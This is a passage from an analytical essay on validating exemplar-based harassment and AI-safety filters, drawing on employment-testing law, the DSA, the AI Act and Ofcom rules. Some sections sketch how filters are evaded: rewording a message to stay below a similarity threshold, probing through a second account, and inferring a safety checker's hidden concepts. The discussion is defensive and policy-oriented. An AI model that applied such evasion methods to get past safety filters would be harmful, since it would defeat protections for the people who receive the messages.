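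The four-fifths rule also works badly when nearly everyone passes. In Davidson and colleagues' study, one classifier labelled 17.3 percent of tweets in language associated with Black Americans offensive, compared with 6.5 percent of tweets in white-aligned language. If the classifier had blocked those tweets, 82.7 percent of the first group and 93.5 percent of the second would have passed. The ratio of those rates is 0.88, which is above the rule's 0.80 threshold, although the first group's tweets would have been blocked 2.7 times as often. The Guidelines allow agencies to act on smaller differences that matter in practice, but a regulator of filters would do better to compare false-positive rates from the start. Most platforms don't know their users' race, so they would have to test with dialects or names of groups.

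An employer can watch a typist work and list what the job involves. There is no equivalent way to list what harassment involves, and people disagree about its boundaries. A stalker can also rewrite a message until it passes the filter, which job applicants can rarely do with their answers. An operator can add an exemplar to a filter within minutes, while an employment test may stay the same for years. Content evidence for a filter therefore needs a stated definition, input from people who receive the messages, and a date.

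### What moderation and AI law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, the main European law on online platforms, has the most direct rule. Article 15 requires providers to publish yearly moderation reports, which must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated moderation. Article 42 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months and break these indicators down by official EU language.

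An operator can satisfy that wording and still reveal very little. In the example with 10,000 messages, the harassment filter has an accuracy of 98.6 percent and an error rate of 1.4 percent, but those figures don't show that a third of its blocks are mistakes or that it misses 40 percent of the harassment. Some platforms have instead reported how many automated removals they later reversed. If 12 of the 60 wrongly blocked senders complained and the platform reinstated ten of their messages, the reported error rate would be 10 out of 180, or 5.6 percent. The platform would be counting the other 48 wrongful blocks as correct because those senders didn't complain.

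The breakdown by language comes closest to evidence of coverage. A large platform whose filter defines harm with five English phrases would also have to publish a figure for Maltese. But neither article requires a breakdown by kind of harm, so the platform could report a single figure for threats and insults combined.

The Act defines content moderation as dealing with content that users of a service provide. This clearly covers a filter on posts, but a filter on a chatbot's own answers doesn't easily fit the definition. Lawyers also disagree about when a chatbot counts as a service the Act regulates.

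The EU's AI Act covers AI systems generally but sets strict rules for only some. High-risk systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their developers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. Training and testing data must be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, which is close to requiring coverage. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring and exams but not ordinary content moderation. The harassment filter might count as high-risk if an employer used it to monitor and evaluate staff. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments, mainly to delay these duties for listed uses from August 2026 until December 2027 at the latest.

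Another part of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through "adversarial testing", and to reduce serious risks. It covers filters indirectly, as one way to reduce those risks. The Act doesn't require developers to show that a filter's examples represent the harm it is supposed to stop.

Evaluators could check coverage on a large scale. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the AI Act's taxonomy of model capabilities. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6 percent concerned models' tendency to make things up. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Evaluators could compare phrases with a blueprint for harassment in the same way.

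In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires the regulator, Ofcom, to consider a technology's "accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias" before recommending automatic detection. In 2025 Ofcom proposed that some services use such technology where it meets criteria based on these qualities. Under Ofcom's existing code on illegal content, services that match images against known child abuse material should already balance precision and recall, so the code takes account of what a filter misses. The law covers platforms and search services. Ofcom explained in 2024 that it also covers chatbots in some cases, such as when users can share a chatbot's output with one another, and the government has since said it wants to extend the law to other chatbots.

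The US standards agency NIST has a voluntary framework that applies to any AI system, including chatbot filters. Its first requirement for trustworthy AI is that a system be "valid and reliable". The framework recommends using test data that reflects the expected conditions of use and recording where the results may not hold. An operator who took this seriously would include coverage in its testing. NIST (2025) has also published an outline for a standard on testing and validating AI, meant to help developers design suitable tests for particular systems.

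| Rule | Key words | Online platforms | Filters on AI models | Evidence of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Accuracy and "possible rate of error" | Yes, except small firms | Unclear | Only by language, for the largest services |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | "Appropriate level of accuracy" | Only for listed uses | Only for listed uses | Representative data |
| AI Act, most capable models | "Adversarial testing" | No | Indirectly | Not specified |
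| Online Safety Act | "Accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias" | Yes | For some chatbots | Not specified |
| NIST framework | "Valid and reliable" | Voluntary | Voluntary | Realistic test data |

None of these rules requires an operator to show that the examples behind a filter cover the harm it is named for. Regulators could get much of this evidence by asking operators for recall on each main kind of harm and the definition the labellers used. The Digital Services Act's breakdown by language shows that such a requirement is possible.

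### When one company supplies the engine and another the phrases

A vendor such as AWS or Microsoft provides the embedding model and the decision rule, and the customer provides the definition and the examples. If the filter misses a threat, the vendor can say the customer chose poor examples, and the customer can say the model put the threat in the wrong part of the embedding space.

American testing rules hold both the publishers and the users of a test responsible. The EEOC Guidelines say that test publishers have a professional obligation to provide evidence of validity, but that employers remain responsible for complying. An employment agency that devises a test for an employer must follow the Guidelines' standards even if the employer didn't ask it to. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* also call validation a joint responsibility, with the user making the final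 judgment about whether the evidence fits the local setting. The Digital Services Act places its reporting duty on the platform, no matter who built the filter.

An employer may borrow a publisher's study only if the jobs are substantially the same and nothing else is likely to change the result. That condition is hard to meet for an exemplar filter, because a vendor's accuracy figure comes from the vendor's own phrases and other lists can give very different results. The borrowed evidence might support the scoring inference, for example by showing that misspellings barely change the scores, but it can't show that this customer's five phrases represent harassment.

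Responsibility for the evidence can reasonably be divided according to who is able to provide it. The vendor can test the engine across languages and dialects, say how it combines similarities, and give notice before changing the model. The customer has to write the definition, check the phrases against it, sample local messages, and answer for the decision. Customers can redraw lists and run functional tests even on a closed service, so the vendor isn't responsible for everything they don't know about the filter. But customers can't keep an old engine running after the vendor withdraws it, so they need either a fixed version or enough warning to run their frozen test set on both the old and new engines.

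### Whether consequences belong in the file

The seventh line of the table concerns what happens after the filter acts. Messick's view that such consequences can count against a test's validity has critics, including the American testing expert James Popham. In 1997 Popham agreed that testers should study consequences but objected to putting them under validity, which he took to concern whether an inference from a score is accurate. An accurate inference can lead to a bad decision, and using "validity" to judge both makes it harder to tell whether the inference or the decision was wrong.

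Suppose the harassment filter correctly holds back a former partner's threats, and the partner turns up at the recipient's door instead. Popham would say that the scores were valid and the policy should be reviewed. Messick would largely agree, because the visit didn't happen because the filter missed a phrase or reacted to an irrelevant topic. They would disagree more about a filter that blocks a support group because its members quote insults. Messick would count the harm to the group as evidence against the validity of the score, while Popham would look for the error in the inference drawn from the score and treat the harm as a separate reason to fix that error.

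Lorrie Shepard, an education researcher, argued against Popham in the same year that consequences can't be left out when they are part of the reason for using a test. A school that places children in a remedial class claims they will learn more there. A platform that holds back messages likewise claims recipients will be better off.

Under Kane's framework, it matters less whether "validity" covers the use of a score as well as its accuracy, because the decision based on the score needs support either way. The definition still affects who must provide that support. If validity covers only accuracy, a vendor can sell a "validated" engine without asking what customers do with it. Popham's distinction between accuracy and consequences helps find faults, but a file that covered only accuracy would omit the filter's effects, which are the reason for having it. Recording consequences separately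 keeps the distinction and includes those effects.

### Cost to small operators

The Office of Legal Counsel complains that the hiring rules list 34 "essential" items of documentation for criterion evidence, 19 for content evidence and 25 for construct evidence, and that employers depend on long technical manuals to understand the rules. That complaint deserves attention even from readers who reject the opinion's constitutional argument. A small forum that had to document 25 items for each filter might switch its filters off, which could leave its users worse off than imperfect filters would.

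A basic file takes fairly little work to put together. If the platform writes 20 test messages for each of the 12 cells in its blueprint, then adds a sample of 1,000 messages that the filter let through and the 180 that it blocked, it has 1,420 messages to label. Three people spending 15 seconds each on every message would take about 18 hours in total.

If the sample of 1,000 contained eight harassing messages, the filter could plausibly have missed from about 40 to 154 in total, which would put its recall between 44 and 75 percent. Reading 4,000 messages would narrow the recall range to about 52 to 68 percent if the share of harassment stayed the same, but it would raise the total work to about 55 hours. A small platform could publish the wider range and explain why it is wide, which would still be more informative than a single figure of 98.6 percent.

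Several forums could also share a blueprint and test messages, and then each check its own phrases and a sample of its own traffic. The EEOC Guidelines encourage employers to run validity studies together, and don't require separate evidence from each one unless local conditions are likely to change the result. The Guidelines also let an employer keep using a test while a study is under way, if substantial evidence already supports it. Filter operators need a similar allowance, because they can't wait for a panel when facing a sudden campaign of abuse. Phrases added in an emergency could expire after a month unless someone has tested them.

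Lawmakers can also exempt the smallest operators, as the Digital Services Act does for the moderation reports it requires. Exemptions make less sense for vendors, because one engine may serve thousands of small customers and testing it for dialect bias costs the same however many it serves.

### Whether publishing the examples helps people evade the filter

Operators have good reasons to keep their exemplars secret. Under the highest-similarity rule, a stalker who had the five phrases and the same embedding model could reword a threat until its similarity to each phrase fell below 0.75 before sending it. Without the phrases, the stalker would have to test messages on the platform, where the operator might notice. Some exemplars, like those in Cisco's constitutions, are also harmful in themselves.

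But secrecy is weaker protection than it looks, because anyone who can open a second account can send messages to it and see which arrive. Researchers have also worked out the unpublished concepts in Stable Diffusion's safety checker. Secrecy also hides mistakes, such as an exemplar that blocks ordinary messages about moving house, from users who might have pointed them out.

Test publishers face the same problem, since a leaked exam question is useless. They commonly publish the blueprint and some sample questions but keep the live questions secret. The EEOC Guidelines contain a similar compromise, under which employers should give people a reasonable chance to be retested but may take steps to keep the test secure.

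A platform could publish its definition, its blueprint, the tests it ran and most of the results, and show the phrases and thresholds only to an independent auditor. Even the blueprint carries some risk. If a table shows that the filter catches only 10 percent of coded threats, stalkers can learn which kind to send. The platform could give the auditor that figure first and publish it after a fixed period, whether or not the filter has improved. Without a deadline, the platform could withhold its worst results indefinitely.

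The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to relevant data. These audits check compliance with the Act and may not examine whether a filter's examples cover the harm. An auditor who depends on the platform for next year's contract may also be reluctant to fail it. Requiring the auditor to report on every line of the file, including lines with no evidence, would make a vague approval harder to write. To check that the platform hasn't shown one list and installed another, the auditor could send a few hundred test messages through the live filter and compare its decisions with those the inspected list should produce.
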